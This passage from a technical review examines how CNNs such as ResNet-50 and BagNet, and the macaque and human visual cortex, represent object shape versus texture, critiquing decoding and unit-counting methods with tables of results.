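Hermann and colleagues found that shape became harder to decode in the fully connected layers of AlexNet and after the averaging step of ResNet-50, and they suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. In ResNet-50, averaging discards any information that depends on comparing positions. However, a new classifier trained to decode shape before this step also has 49 times as many inputs as one trained after it, so some of its advantage may come from having more ways to fit the training images.

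High decoding accuracy is also possible without a general representation of shape. The cue-conflict set has 1,200 usable images but only 160 object photographs, so each outline appears seven or eight times on average. If the researchers put copies of the same outline in both the training and test sets, the new classifier could have learned to recognise individual outlines. The problem would be worse for texture, because all the textures come from only 48 pictures.

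### Counting units that encode shape

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how many units encode each cue. They repainted photographs from Pascal VOC with five textures and formed two kinds of pairs. A shape pair is the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different categories in the same texture. If a unit encodes shape, its responses to the two images in a shape pair should be correlated. For normally distributed responses with correlation $\rho$, the information the two responses share is at least

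$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2),$$

so a stronger correlation means that the unit preserves more of what the images have in common. The researchers added up the correlations for each kind of pair and used a softmax to divide the 2,048 units of the last stage between shape, texture and everything else:

| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |
| BagNet-17 | 278 | 839 |
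| BagNet-33 | 284 | 825 |
| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-152 | 371 | 661 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized images | 536 | 477 |

The order is plausible. Networks with wider windows have more shape units, and training on stylized images shifts the balance towards shape. Most of that shift occurs in the last stage, where the share of shape units rises from 17.0% to 26.2%, while the first three stages hardly change.

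The absolute numbers are much less credible. Each BagNet-9 feature depends on only 9 by 9 pixels, yet the network supposedly has 79% as many shape units as ResNet-50. One reason is that the two images in a shape pair share every local contour that survives the repainting, so a unit that detects short edges may count as a shape unit. Another is that a softmax never assigns a share of zero, so even a network with no shape information would be assigned some shape units. The method is better for comparing networks than for counting the units that represent an object's form.

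In a second experiment, Islam and colleagues tried to recover the silhouette of an object from a frozen network. They trained a small read-out of one convolutional layer, either to separate objects from the background or to name the category at every pixel. The scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect:

| Layers read from ResNet-50 | Object or background | Category at each pixel |
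|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| Last stage, random weights | 48.0 | 6.1 |

A read-out from the fourth stage separates objects from the background as well as one from the fifth, but is much worse at naming them. A network can therefore represent where an object is without representing what it is. The silhouettes also appear early in training. In a separate series of training snapshots, the read-out reached 97% of its final score for separating objects from the background after 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet.

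A read-out could produce a good silhouette without using global shape. If it marked fur as object and grass as background at each position, the marked area would have the outline of a dog. Results on repainted test images support this possibility. The score for separating objects from the background in these images was 45.7 for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 60.3 for the one trained on stylized images, although the unfamiliar look of the images may also have hurt the first network. A network can also give a correct shape answer without a complete silhouette. In one example, a network trained on stylized images recognised a bird, but the read-out could recover only part of its outline.

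### Texture-like responses in visual cortex

People judge objects mainly by shape. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) used natural images of objects and synthetic ones with similar visual features in scrambled arrangements. People are very sensitive to such differences in objects, but the researchers found evidence that the brain regions that respond selectively to object categories do not distinguish the two kinds of image. They concluded that the representation in these regions resembles that of a texture.

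Recordings from macaques support the same conclusion. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* (2024) varied the shape, texture and pose of new objects and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. The researchers could decode both shape and texture from the responses, but texture more accurately. When they used the responses to choose which of two images matched a third, the choices consistently favoured the image with the same texture, about as strongly as those of artificial networks did. They suggest that the brain needs further computation, perhaps in later areas, to produce the shape preference seen in behaviour.

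Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, let neurons in macaques guide the creation of images, much as feature visualization does for artificial units. An algorithm repeatedly changed the images to increase a neuron's firing rate. One image generator produced texture-like patterns, and the other produced realistic objects. The table shows how often each succeeded in significantly raising the firing rate:

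| Brain area | Texture-like images | Object images |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the first cortical stage | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate stage | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the last area, the two methods worked about equally well, and the best images for a neuron often shared a local pattern. For one recording site, the first generator produced a brown curved surface, and the second produced a bird on grass with a similar curved edge along its neck. The site evidently responded to the curve, whether or not it was part of a bird. Responses to the object images also tended to develop later than responses to the textures.

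Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on CNN units. The texture-like generator produced stronger responses at every layer they tested, including the final classification layer. This may partly be because it is more flexible, since it also reproduced arbitrary photographs more faithfully than the object generator. But the neuron experiments used the same generators, and the advantage disappeared in the posterior inferotemporal cortex.

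These findings make it risky to use the features in one layer of a system to infer how the whole system classifies objects. A brain with texture-like features can still support judgements based on shape if later stages combine those features suitably. A standard ResNet-50 can do much less to combine features after its last convolution, because only an average over positions and a linear classifier remain.
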